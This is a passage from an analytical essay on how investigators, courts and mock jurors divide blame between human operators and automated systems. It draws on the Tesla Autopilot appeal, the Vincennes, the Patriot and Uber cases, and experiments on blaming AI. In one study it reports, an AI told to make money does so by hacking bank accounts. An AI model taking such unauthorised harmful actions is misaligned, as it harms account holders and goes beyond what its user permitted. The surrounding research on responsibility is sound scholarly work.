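Tesla's defence starts with the fact that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's control of speed and stops it from braking. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade associations joined, argues that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the results of such recklessness. Under Florida law, a design is judged by the knowledge and technology available when the product was made. According to the brief, the three missing features were not customary in 2019, and ordinary buyers would not have expected them.

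This argument is strongest for the braking. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake needlessly and may be hit from behind. NHTSA also investigated complaints of sudden braking in the inquiry it closed in July 2026. The argument is weaker for the other two features. Since 2017, General Motors had been selling a car whose hands-free system worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver's eyes. Few cars had such a system, but Tesla could not argue that the technology did not exist.

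It is harder to know whether either feature would have saved Benavides. A limit on where Autopilot worked would have left McGee to steer on that road, but people also reach for dropped phones in cars without Autopilot, and some of them crash. The plaintiffs' case depends on the claim that McGee took his eyes off the road for as long as he did because he believed the car would keep him safe. His testimony supports this, but he had a reason to shift some of the blame to Tesla.

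The Chamber also argues that manufacturers need not warn people of the obvious danger of driving while distracted. But the danger that mattered here was less obvious, because a driver may know that he should watch the road and still not realise that resting a foot on the accelerator has turned off the braking he is relying on.

Punitive damages look like the most vulnerable part of the judgment. The Chamber contends that Florida does not allow them against a manufacturer that has met industry standards. It cites *Tesla, Inc. v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court refused in 2025 to let the widow of the driver who died at Delray Beach seek punitive damages from Tesla. *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026), from the Washington Legal Foundation, a business-oriented legal group, also argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. NHTSA had accepted Tesla's safeguards against misuse in 2017, which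 makes it harder to call the company's conduct in 2019 grossly negligent. However, the agency later described Tesla as an outlier, which weakens the argument that the company was following the rest of the industry.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla and have asked the court to reverse the judgment or, failing that, to cut the punitive award to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

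The Chamber warns that verdicts of this size will lead manufacturers to abandon technology that saves lives. A company might well hesitate to sell a driver-assistance system if one careless customer can cost it $243 million. However, the plaintiffs objected to selling the system without particular safeguards, not to assisted driving itself, and a manufacturer could respond by adding those safeguards.

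### What the name tells a driver

Under one of Florida's two tests, a product's design is defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. Advertising shapes those expectations, so a company that exaggerates what its product can do may raise the standard a jury applies to that product. The exaggeration may also partly excuse a driver, since someone who misjudges a system because of its maker's misleading description is less to blame than someone who ignores a clear one.

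NHTSA acknowledged in 2017 that officials elsewhere had raised concerns about the name "Autopilot", but said the matter was outside the scope of its investigation. In 2024 it wrote that the name suggests "drivers not being in control" and may lead them to trust the system too much. It added that other manufacturers generally preferred words such as "assist", "sense" or "team".

California acted on the same concern in 2022, when its Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses car makers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". An administrative law judge agreed and proposed suspending the company's licences for 30 days. The department adopted the finding in December 2025 but gave Tesla time to correct its marketing before any suspension of sales. By February 2026 Tesla had stopped using the term "Autopilot" to market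 its cars in California, and it avoided the suspension. It then sued the department to overturn the ruling, according to the news digest Infodrops (2026).

The department did not have to show that any particular driver had believed the name, but private claimants may have to show more. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ended class-action status for customers who said that Tesla had deceived them about its cars' ability to drive themselves. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reported that the judges found no proof that every class member had seen the same statement on Tesla's website. The customers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

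A misleading name can be a good reason to penalise a manufacturer even if it did not cause a particular driver to look away. The name "Autopilot" had not misled the Culver City driver, for instance, but he still hit a fire truck.

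## How the reports attribute causes to people and machines

Accident investigators do not assign responsibility in percentages, as a jury can, so readers have to infer the investigators' view from which event they name first, how they describe the machine and whom they ask to make changes. The table compares the official inquiries in the four cases on these points.

| Case | Investigators and their independence | Main cause named | How they described the machine | Main "had X happened" claim | Who received recommendations | Who was punished |
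|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | A rear admiral on the staff of the general who ordered the inquiry; not independent | Fogarty named no single cause; Crowe named Iran's actions | Aegis "functioned as designed" | Had the captain relied only on Aegis data, he might not have fired | The US Navy, the ship's captain, aviation authorities | Nobody; one officer's censure withdrawn |
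| Patriot, 2003 | The Royal Air Force (RAF) and US Central Command, each with its own forces involved; a Pentagon advisory panel | Tornado: misidentification, with eight contributory factors (RAF), or a failed transponder (Central Command). F/A-18: operators mistook it for a missile | The Tornado met the software's criteria, which the RAF board thought too broad | Had the Tornado answered the IFF query, Patriot would not have engaged it | British forces; the Pentagon | Nobody, as far as is known |
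| Uber, 2018 | NTSB; independent | The operator's failure to watch the road | It never classified the pedestrian correctly, and its design ruled out hard braking | An attentive operator would probably have had time to react | Uber, NHTSA, Arizona, the association of state motor vehicle agencies | The operator, with probation |
| Tesla, four crashes, 2016–2019 | NTSB; independent | Human inattention or failure to yield in three; Autopilot's steering in one | "System limitations", and a design that let drivers disengage | At Williston, either driver could have prevented the crash | Tesla and other manufacturers, NHTSA, SAE | Police cited one truck driver. In other Autopilot crashes, a driver got probation and a jury awarded $243 million against Tesla, which has appealed |

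An investigator's independence does not predict whether it names a person or a machine first. The NTSB, the most independent investigator, usually named a person first. Fogarty's investigation, the least independent, cleared everyone on the American side. After the Tornado's loss, the British and American militaries each emphasised the role of the other's equipment.

The Defense Science Board's independence is harder to judge. The board is meant to give the Pentagon independent advice, and its summary does not represent the department's official position. But its Patriot panel included people from the defence contractors General Dynamics and SAIC, and Raytheon was among the organisations that briefed the panel.

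### What "performed as designed" leaves open

The finding that Aegis worked as designed can mean that nothing was broken, and Fogarty did conclude that no maintenance or equipment problem contributed to the shootdown. It can also mean that the system's output matched its specification, which the tapes support. Even if both are true, the specification may not have suited the crowded Gulf, and Fogarty's remark about tools designed for the open ocean suggests that it did not.

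When parts of his findings leaked in 1988, Time reported that blame had fallen "not on the machines but on the men" operating them. That wording implies that if the machines were not at fault, their operators must have been. But when a machine does what its designers specified and people die, the fault may lie in the specification and with whoever wrote or approved it.

McCarthy's MIT master's thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), describes the underlying mistake as confusing reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it meets its specification, but a system of reliable components can still be unsafe because they may interact in ways nobody planned for. The American side of the Tornado shootdown is a nearly pure example, since the software and the crew both followed their rules and the only component known to have failed was in the aircraft.

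The phrase means even less for a system still under development. The NTSB noted that Uber's system came with "expectations of failure" and reasoned that its danger depended on the safeguards around it. Finding that the software obeyed its braking rules therefore does not settle the main safety question, which is whether those safeguards were adequate.

The finding is still useful to engineers because it shows that replacing a part will not prevent the next accident. The outcome depends heavily on what investigators do next. Of NHTSA's two Autopilot investigations, only the second, which examined whether the design kept drivers engaged, led to a recall.

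### Choosing one "had X happened"

Investigators often test for a cause by imagining the accident without it. A condition is a "but-for" cause of a death if the death would not have happened without it. This test can rule out possible causes, but most accidents have many but-for causes, and the test does not rank them.

In the Uber case, the NTSB found that an attentive operator "would likely have had sufficient time" to avoid Elaine Herzberg or reduce the impact. Its finding about Volvo's emergency braking concerned the risks of testing in general, not what would have happened to Herzberg. The NTSB found that Uber had "removed a layer of safety redundancy" and increased the risks of testing on public roads by switching the braking off without fully replacing it.

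The Board could have used Volvo's simulations to support a more direct statement about the brakes, and may have held back because Volvo ran them. But the wording makes the operator's lapse look like a cause of this death and Uber's decision like a source of general risk.

An operator's attention also depends partly on the company's safeguards and supervision. Uber could have installed a camera that sounded an alarm, as it did after the crash. It could also have kept a second person in the car or supervised its operators more closely. It had 16 supervisors for 254 operators in Tempe, and although its policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a vehicle, it retrained half of those it caught instead. Each of these facts suggests another "had X happened" claim, in which X is something a manager could have done.

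The RAF board expressed different degrees of confidence about what could have prevented the engagement. According to the Ministry of Defence, a working IFF "would have prevented" it, a delay in firing would "probably" have led to reclassification, and better approach procedures "might" have changed the aircraft's route. Central Command therefore had a reason to emphasise the transponder, the condition most certain to have changed the outcome. That emphasis is less useful for preventing the next accident, because transponders will continue to fail.

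British officials differed even in how they described the immediate cause. The RAF board said that a Patriot missile had destroyed the Tornado, which doesn't explain why the missile was fired. Caplin told Parliament that the Patriot battery had misidentified the aircraft "in following its self-defence rules of engagement". He thus attributed the mistake to the soldiers but excused it because they were following their rules.

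Fogarty likewise could have emphasised claims other than the one about the captain's use of Aegis data. His recommendations imply that a better display or an IFF gate that followed its target might have prevented the shootdown. He also made a proposal in the US Department of Defense report that would have made airlines responsible for avoiding the danger. He thought a ship was unlikely to treat an aircraft above 25,000 feet as a threat, so he wanted airliners to climb to that height over land before they crossed the Gulf. He also wanted Washington to warn Iran that ships would regard lower aircraft as suspect. Crist rejected the warning because the matter was already before the International Civil Aviation Organization.

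### Recommendations that go past the named cause

In the Uber case, the NTSB listed the operator first in its causal statement but addressed its recommendations only to organisations. Fogarty mainly asked for changes to equipment, training and procedures, though he also suggested studying whether the Navy could develop a psychological profile for people in such jobs. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Carlucci expected modified displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

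This mismatch between causes and recommendations is understandable, because a statement of cause describes one past event, while a recommendation has to influence people who have not yet made the mistake. An investigator cannot write to all of them, but can write to the organisations that train them and design their equipment.

The Tornado inquiry departs from this pattern. The Ministry of Defence published eight recommendations, five from the board and three from the head of RAF Strike Command. Although most of the contributory factors concern Patriot, none of these recommendations would change Patriot's criteria, firing rules or training. The closest is that British liaison officers should follow up on American actions. The RAF had no authority over the US Army, so it mostly made recommendations about things it could change itself, such as the Tornado's IFF. The board made seven further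 recommendations that the Ministry did not publish, and some of those may have concerned Patriot.

### Why the search for causes stops

Every cause has earlier causes, so an investigator has to stop somewhere. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued in *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents* (1990) that people decide where to stop using practical "stop rules". They stop when the evidence runs out, when they reach a familiar kind of abnormal event that seems a reasonable explanation, or when they find something they know how to fix. None of these marks a natural boundary in the chain of events. He also thought it difficult to trace a cause "through" a person, which makes human error a convenient place to stop.

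The four cases include examples of each rule. The investigators of the F/A-18 shootdown had no recordings from the Patriot battalion. Phone use in the Uber vehicle was a familiar explanation for a road death. The missing cockpit warning in the Tornado was a fault the RAF knew how to correct.

How far an investigator traces an error can determine whether the remedy is to correct the operator or change the operator's job. Crist censured Golf Whiskey, the captain's air-warfare adviser on the Vincennes, for passing on reports without checking them. But Fogarty had already written, in the same US Department of Defense file, that the ship's organisation gave this officer three roles: coordinating air defence for the group of ships, coordinating it for the Vincennes, and reporting the situation by radio. Fogarty concluded that this combination had "degraded his ability" to assess the aircraft independently,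 and recommended that the captain take the radio duty away from the position.

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré examined why people call one necessary condition a cause and treat others as background. They argued that people tend to select whatever is abnormal in the circumstances, or a free and deliberate human act. A fire needs oxygen, but people blame the dropped cigarette because oxygen is normally present. What seems abnormal depends on who is asking. In one of their examples, a peasant might call drought the cause of a famine, while a world food authority might name the government's failure to build up reserves.

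Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser tested how breaking a rule affects judgments about causes in *Causal Judgment and Moral Judgment* (2008). Their participants read about a receptionist who kept pens on her desk. Administrative assistants and professors both regularly took them, although only the assistants were allowed to. One day a professor and an assistant each took a pen, and later the receptionist needed one and had none left. Participants were much more willing to say that the professor had caused the problem, even though both people had done the same thing.

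This helps explain how the NTSB could call Rafaela Vasquez's distraction "typical" and still name it as the probable cause. Her behaviour was common among people who supervise automation, but it broke Uber's rules. Regulators had written hardly any rules for test vehicles, so Uber's own decisions broke few. A machine that performs as designed does what everyone expects, so people treat it as part of the background, like the oxygen in Hart and Honoré's example. If regulators demand little of developers while companies demand constant attention from operators, investigators who look for broken rules will mostly find ones that operators broke.

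An investigator's method also influences which causes the investigator finds. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel compared eight accident investigation manuals. Each manual contained assumptions about how accidents happen, and the causes investigators found reflected those assumptions.

These inquiries show similar influences. Fogarty designated four officers as parties and then devoted much of his report to what individuals had seen and done. The Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board whether the lessons of the war could be built into Patriot and its planned successor. The Board identified shortfalls in IFF, data links and software, which a development programme could address.

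Lundberg and his colleagues added a second principle, "What-You-Find-Is-What-You-Fix". It fits the NTSB's work only if "find" refers to the whole analysis. The Board's recommendations in the Uber case follow from its many pages on the company and its regulators, and someone who read only the one-sentence statement of probable cause would not have expected them.

### A systems analysis of the Tornado shootdown

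Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP, her general model of accidents) to keep investigators from ending their search for causes at the operator. She treats safety as a problem of control, in which each level of an organisation has to keep the level below it within safe limits, called safety constraints, by giving instructions and receiving feedback. Every controller, whether a person or a computer, acts on a "process model", its picture of what it controls. According to Leveson, most accidents happen when that picture is wrong.

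McCarthy, whose thesis Leveson supervised, applied the nine steps of CAST to the Tornado shootdown.

1. **Define the system and its hazards.** The system was the set of arrangements for preventing ground-based missiles from hitting friendly aircraft. The hazards were that a friendly aircraft was within range, that it was not identified as friendly, and that the missile system engaged it.
2. **State the safety constraints.** For example, air and ground forces had to coordinate, and there had to be a way to stop an engagement after launch. McCarthy also required a backup method of identification.
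3. **Draw the control structure.** At the top was the combined headquarters in Qatar. Below it were separate air and land commands, then an RAF wing and a Patriot battalion, and finally the aircraft and the battery.
4. **List the events just before the loss.** McCarthy took these from the Ministry of Defence's summary.
5. **Analyse the physical process.** Patriot misclassified the aircraft, and the battery depended on a single means of identification, which failed.
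6. **Work upwards through the structure.** At each of seven levels, from the battery to the combined headquarters, McCarthy looked for inadequate controls and the reasons for them.
7. **Examine coordination between levels.** He found problems with IFF, the use of airspace and the sharing of radar information.
8. **Look for changes that raised the risk over time.** He identified the loss of the Tornado's IFF and the battery's missing data link.
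9. **Make recommendations.** He made nine, including better training in how to spot and override a wrong classification.

The official summary had already identified most of the problems, but McCarthy traced several of them to other parts of the organisation. He emphasised that somebody had consciously decided to let the battery operate without its communications equipment to protect nearby troops. He also argued, without citing a source, that battalion headquarters could have sent narrower missile criteria over the radio relay for the crew to enter by hand. If he is right, officers in Kuwait could have corrected the broad criteria without waiting for new software.

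McCarthy also questioned why nobody had noticed a silent transponder during an entire combat mission. An RAF missile unit that routinely checked departing aircraft had neither reported the Tornado nor logged a fault. He suggested that the unit might have failed to query the aircraft, and recommended an investigation. He also pointed out that if a ground crew loads the wrong codes and then tests the transponder against those same codes, the test will not reveal the error.

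His most useful finding is that people at five levels were relying on the same device, encrypted IFF. The battery's crew thought it would identify friendly aircraft, and the Tornado's crew thought theirs was working. The RAF wing expected pilots to learn of any fault in flight. The combined headquarters believed a check on the ground was enough, and the battalion may have let the battery operate alone because IFF would still protect aircraft. The Ministry's summary lists the failed IFF as one of eight contributory factors, so a reader could easily miss how many other safeguards depended on it.

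The thesis has important weaknesses. McCarthy worked mainly from two short public summaries and did no interviews, so his accounts of what headquarters staff believed are partly guesses. His analysis also has a stop rule, because its control structure ends at the headquarters in Qatar and leaves out Raytheon and the Army organisations that developed Patriot and set its training. A systems method can trace causes beyond the operator, but only to the organisations included in that structure. As a result, McCarthy attributes inadequate training to battalion headquarters, whereas Hawley traced it to the whole air-defence branch. McCarthy also required a way to stop a missile after launch, but he never examined whether the crew could have done so.

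### The case for naming the person

Investigators have good reasons to name the person closest to an accident. Uber's operator was there to catch the system's mistakes, and a report that played down her inattention would leave out the failure of the main remaining safeguard. The evidence about her was also unusually direct, because a camera recorded where she was looking. Linking Uber's safety culture to her behaviour that night requires more inference.

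The clearest difference between the fatal trip and earlier ones was that a pedestrian was crossing the road. Vasquez may have looked away on earlier trips too. This weakens one possible defense of the NTSB's ranking, which is that Uber's poor safety management cannot explain why this trip ended in a death because it was present on every earlier trip.

A short statement of cause also gives readers a sense of which causes matter most. McCarthy found failings at all seven levels and did not rank them, which is little help to a commander who can make only one change. His analysis assumes, but does not test, two of the principles he takes from Leveson: that operator error is a product of the environment and that "blame is the enemy of safety". Applied consistently, the first principle would also excuse managers, because they too work under pressures that other people create.

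These are reasons to include the operator in a causal statement, but investigators need not put the operator first. The NTSB began its Mountain View statement with Autopilot's steering and named Tesla and NHTSA in its Delray Beach statement, and both are as clear as the statement about Vasquez.

### The limits of four famous cases

These cases are well known because people died and the automation attracted attention. They can show that a pattern exists, but not how common it is. They also leave out most occasions when an operator caught a machine's mistake, since those rarely lead to a public report, so the comparison cannot show how often human supervision works.

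The four cases are not independent, because the NTSB investigated both the Uber and the Tesla crashes, and all four involved American forces or companies. The public record is also uneven, because the Defense Science Board's full report is classified and Central Command published only a summary of its F/A-18 findings.

In 2022, Ethiopia's accident investigators concluded that repeated nose-down commands from flight-control software most probably caused the 2019 crash of a Boeing 737 MAX. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that the software belonged in the probable cause, but said the statement should also acknowledge that the pilots could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures.

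## Whether operators absorb blame that belongs elsewhere

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that official reports and news coverage can leave operators with blame that belongs to other people. The paper compares the operator to the crumple zone of a car, because the operator absorbs the blame for a failure and this protects the technology's reputation. However, an investigator who names the operator first may simply be describing what happened.

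Elish argues that operators can end up with blame that belongs elsewhere even when no one sets out to make them scapegoats, because of how engineers divide up the work, how regulators certify machines and how journalists report accidents.

### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

In March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally stopped the flow of secondary cooling water while trying to clear a clogged pipe. The reactor shut down automatically and emergency pumps started. But a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The emergency supply could not get through because workers had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. The control room had no direct reading of the water level. Operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full, concluded that there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency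 pumps. Over a third of the core melted.

Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran a headline blaming the accident "Primarily on Human Error". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But she objects to ending the explanation there, because managers had ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters and had told workers to take shortcuts when testing the valves.

Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the computers withdrew the protections that normally keep a pilot from stalling the aircraft. A junior pilot pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. When the nose was far too high, the computer rejected the sensor readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response,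 the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. French investigators cited the crew's responses, training and the feedback the aircraft gave the pilots, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced them on this aircraft.

Engineers, managers, regulators and software all help to control a modern airliner, but US rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for it. Elish concluded that as control spread, "responsibility has not scaled accordingly". Certification adds to the problem because regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover itself causes a crash, only the pilot can then be said to have failed.

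Elish chose these cases to illustrate the idea, and much of her evidence about blame comes from headlines, so the cases cannot show how common the pattern is. She also gave a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. Patients sued the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and the story became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly immediately after highly publicised accidents.

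### Testing the idea on the four cases

The term "moral crumple zone" is only useful if it excludes some blamed operators. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies it very broadly, covering the Uber crash, Chernobyl and nurses who check a medical chatbot's advice. It describes operators as absorbing responsibility "whether or not the operator's agency contributes to avoiding failure". On that reading, almost any blamed operator qualifies. A stricter test, closer to Elish's definition, requires that the operator had limited control, received most of the blame and thereby protected someone else who deserved a share of it.

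| Case | How much control the operators had | Who received most of the blame | Whom this protected | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | The captain could have waited, but his crew gave him false information | Iran, according to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The Navy and the designers of its displays | Poor |
| Patriot | A minute or less, using a display they had learned to trust | The system and the way the Army used it, in most reports | Nobody, except where Central Command stressed the Tornado's transponder | Poor |
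| Uber | Time to brake, if the operator had been watching | The operator, who alone faced criminal charges | Possibly Uber | Closest |
| Tesla | Drivers could brake at any time, but the system made it easy to stop watching | Drivers at first, later Tesla as well | Tesla, until the 2023 recall | Partial |

The Vincennes case fits badly because Fogarty found nobody culpable for the crew's mistakes, and Crowe then blamed Iran and the airliner. Some of the blame therefore fell on the airliner's pilot, who was dead and had no control over Aegis. Some people similarly accused the Tornado's crew of leaving their IFF off, until the British board cleared them. Elish noticed a milder version in Google's early tests of driverless cars. In its announcements, the company attributed all but one of the cars' accidents to human drivers, although the cars may have behaved in ways that other drivers did not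 expect.

Excusing operators can protect an organisation as effectively as blaming them. Clearing the Vincennes's crew did not shift responsibility to anyone else in the Navy. If the crew had done nothing culpable and Aegis had worked as designed, nobody had to answer for the displays or for the instruction to treat every aircraft from Iran as an enemy.

In the Patriot case, the soldiers had very limited control, but the Defense Science Board mostly faulted the system, and no crew member is known to have been punished. The Army board came closest to creating a moral crumple zone when it recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting missiles that were only seconds from their target. In contrast, *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) describes how the American military punished personnel after its attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, while nobody at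 higher levels took responsibility for the systems behind the attack.

Vasquez is the hardest person to classify because Uber had removed safeguards around her, but she was also breaking a rule she knew, at least if she was looking at her own phone. Her fault does not excuse Uber's. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) likewise describes her as negligent, but objects that she "alone carried criminal liability" despite well-documented engineering failures.

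It is less clear that blaming Vasquez protected Uber. Attention did turn to her early. According to Elish, Tempe's police chief said soon after the crash that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and that charges against the operator were possible. But Polk cleared the company of criminal liability more than a year before a grand jury indicted Vasquez. The NTSB, which named Vasquez first, also published the most detailed criticism of Uber.

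The road cases do not match the suggestion in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that operators carry liability because they are often the easiest people to sue. Herzberg's family settled with Uber, and the plaintiffs in *Benavides* settled with the driver and took Tesla to trial, where they won far more than a driver could usually pay. Prosecutors, however, charged only the people behind the wheel, so in these cases the moral crumple zone exists mostly in criminal law.

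The Tesla cases partly support Elish's point about timing. NHTSA found no defect in 2017, when the drivers' inattention was the obvious explanation, and changed its view after examining hundreds of crashes. After the crash in Spring, Texas, however, early suspicion fell on the automation.

### What experiments show about blame

Real accidents differ in too many ways for researchers to tell from them whether people are biased against the human operator. Experimenters can test for this bias by keeping the story the same and changing only whether the operator or the automated system made the mistake.

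Awad and colleagues (2020) wrote stories about a car with a main driver and a second driver whose job was to correct the first. Either could be a human or a machine, and each story ended with a pedestrian's death. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both failed to act, as in Williston and Tempe, the 786 participants in the first study rated the human about 17 points higher on a 100-point scale of blame and causal responsibility.

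People were also more lenient towards the machine when a human was present. In that study, a machine acting as the main driver scored 57 with a human supervisor and 68 with a machine supervisor, although it had done the same thing. This may explain why other experiments seem to contradict these results. *The Double Standard of Ownership* cites research in which people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents. People may judge a machine more harshly when it drives alone than when a human can share the blame.

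The bias was much smaller in the best sample, 2,000 people representative of the US population. After reading realistic newspaper articles about such a crash, they blamed the human only 2.6 points more, a gap that would rarely decide who wins a lawsuit. The same kind of article had produced a gap of nearly 11 points among 375 people in the preceding study, so the format does not explain the drop.

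More recent studies have moved from cars to office work and AI agents. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with 302, 602, 296 and 601 participants, in which a bank's two-member loan team made a harmful mistake, such as rejecting applicants from a protected group. Nothing in the story showed which member was at fault. Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility out of 100 when the other member was an AI instead of a second human, even when they imagined themselves as the human. The researchers explain this by suggesting that people see an AI as having less freedom to choose. They did not preregister the studies (publish their plans in advance), and every study was set in a bank.

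People can also blame the AI more than the human, as Carro and Lagnado (2026) found in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. In their first experiment, 50 participants read about a user who asked an AI to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. In a second experiment, the user ordered the hacking, and the ratings were about 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. Participants mostly blamed whoever chose the harmful act.

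Participants still held humans to a stricter standard. Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a human to make money and the human chose to hack the accounts. The human received a blame score of about 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same choice.

*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* also counts against the strong form of Elish's claim, that responsibility stays with the human no matter how much control moves away from them. Participants in three groups read about a legal decision with low, moderate or high AI involvement. As the AI's role grew, the average rating of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale, while the AI's average rating rose from 1.99 to 4.76.

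How much people blame an operator may depend as much on who else they are asked to judge as on the facts. When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story, participants blamed the user less but judged the AI about the same. Kevin Aziz Riad's charging documents did not mention Autopilot, and according to Vasquez's lawyers, her grand jury heard nothing about Uber's decision to remove the second operator. If jurors react as these participants did, they will blame an operator more when the company is left out of the case.

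### Jurors and the human who overrules a machine

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in lawsuits against a radiologist. In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. When no AI was involved, 56% of participants sided with the patient. When an AI had also missed the bleed, half did, so the AI's error did not make participants more likely to side against the radiologist. The share rose to nearly three-quarters when the AI had found the bleed.

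A follow-up study suggests that the employer's choice of procedure affects this blame. After an AI had flagged a scan, 75% of mock jurors faulted a radiologist who read it once and missed the bleed, but 53% faulted one who missed it after two readings, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. AJMC (2026) cautioned that the study cannot predict real verdicts. Still, a hospital that allows time for only one reading saves money and may expose its radiologists to more blame.

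Operators may have the authority to overrule a machine but be blamed more for overruling it wrongly than for following a bad recommendation. Those who expect this have a reason to defer to the machine. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 US adults judged a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation before a patient came to harm. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) summarises the American evidence as showing that jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting an AI's advice.

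A court cannot hold an AI at fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, examined where people shift the blame they would otherwise give the AI. They gave 199 US participants two stories each about harm involving generative AI and asked them to divide the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again.

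One participant's answers about a leaked manuscript show how blame can shift. The two middle rows give the researchers' benchmarks.

| Percentage of fault | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| If the deployer took the AI's whole share | 10 | 55 | 35 | n/a |
| If the other shares grew in proportion | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 | n/a |
| Second answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | n/a |

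The proportional benchmark multiplies each person's first share by 100/(100 − *a*), where *a* is the AI's share. Here the multiplier is 100/85, or about 1.18. This participant raised the victim's and user's shares by more than that and lowered the deployer's.

Under the benchmark that assigns all of the AI's blame to the deployer, some of that blame moved to the victim or user in 71 of 97 answers (73%). But participants may not share the moral view that the deployer should take it all. Under the proportional benchmark, the figure was 26 of 95 (27%). This lower figure is better evidence of a bias, and it means most participants did not single out the victim or user. It also shows, as the cases of the airliner's pilot and the Tornado's crew had suggested, that a moral crumple zone need not be an operator.

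### The opposite worry: nobody to blame

Elish feared that blame would fall on the wrong person. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had earlier argued, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), that there might be nobody who could fairly be blamed. People are normally responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may act on rules that its manufacturer never wrote and its operator does not know. Matthias thought that neither has enough control over such a machine to be fairly held responsible for harm it causes.

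Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose that such a weapon commits what would be a war crime if a soldier did it. Sparrow considered three candidates for responsibility:

- The programmers, who may have warned the army about the weapon's limits and cannot control choices it makes for itself.
- The commanding officer, who sent the weapon into battle but did not choose its target.
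- The machine, which cannot suffer and so, in his view, cannot be punished.

Sparrow held that fighting a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that using autonomous weapons would be wrong.

The most direct reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they cannot predict its exact result. A commander who uses a weapon knowing that nobody can foresee its targets has chosen to take that risk, like someone who lets a dangerous dog off the lead. Sparrow anticipated this reply and accepted it for weapons that sometimes miss, but he thought it unfair to hold the commander responsible in the same way for a machine's own decisions. His answer depends on how much the machine decides for itself, and it is weaker if the people who deployed it could foresee the general kind of harm.

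These kinds of failure were foreseeable in all four cases here. Anyone could know that pedestrians cross roads away from crosswalks without predicting that Uber's software would misjudge Elaine Herzberg in particular. Army tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, and Tesla's engineers had considered inattentive drivers. These cases look more like what the philosopher Maximilian Kiener calls responsibility abundance, which Nyilasy and colleagues describe as having so many possible candidates that responsibility is hard to attribute clearly. Each candidate can blame the others, and victims may be left in much the same position as if nobody were to blame.

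Operators can also feel less responsible without shifting the blame to anyone else. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone and chose how to respond to emergencies. An AI left them six, four, two or one of the possible actions, and the last emergency ended in a crash whatever they did. People with one action felt less responsible than everyone else, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with more. The people with one action did not hold the developer more responsible to make up for it, so their ratings assigned less responsibility in total.

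The two worries are closely connected because an organisation that fears a responsibility gap can fill it by putting a person at the controls, whether or not that person can do much. Hawley's "warm body" at the Patriot console satisfied the requirement for human control in this way. The organisation then has someone to blame, but the safety problem remains because nobody is able to prevent the accident.

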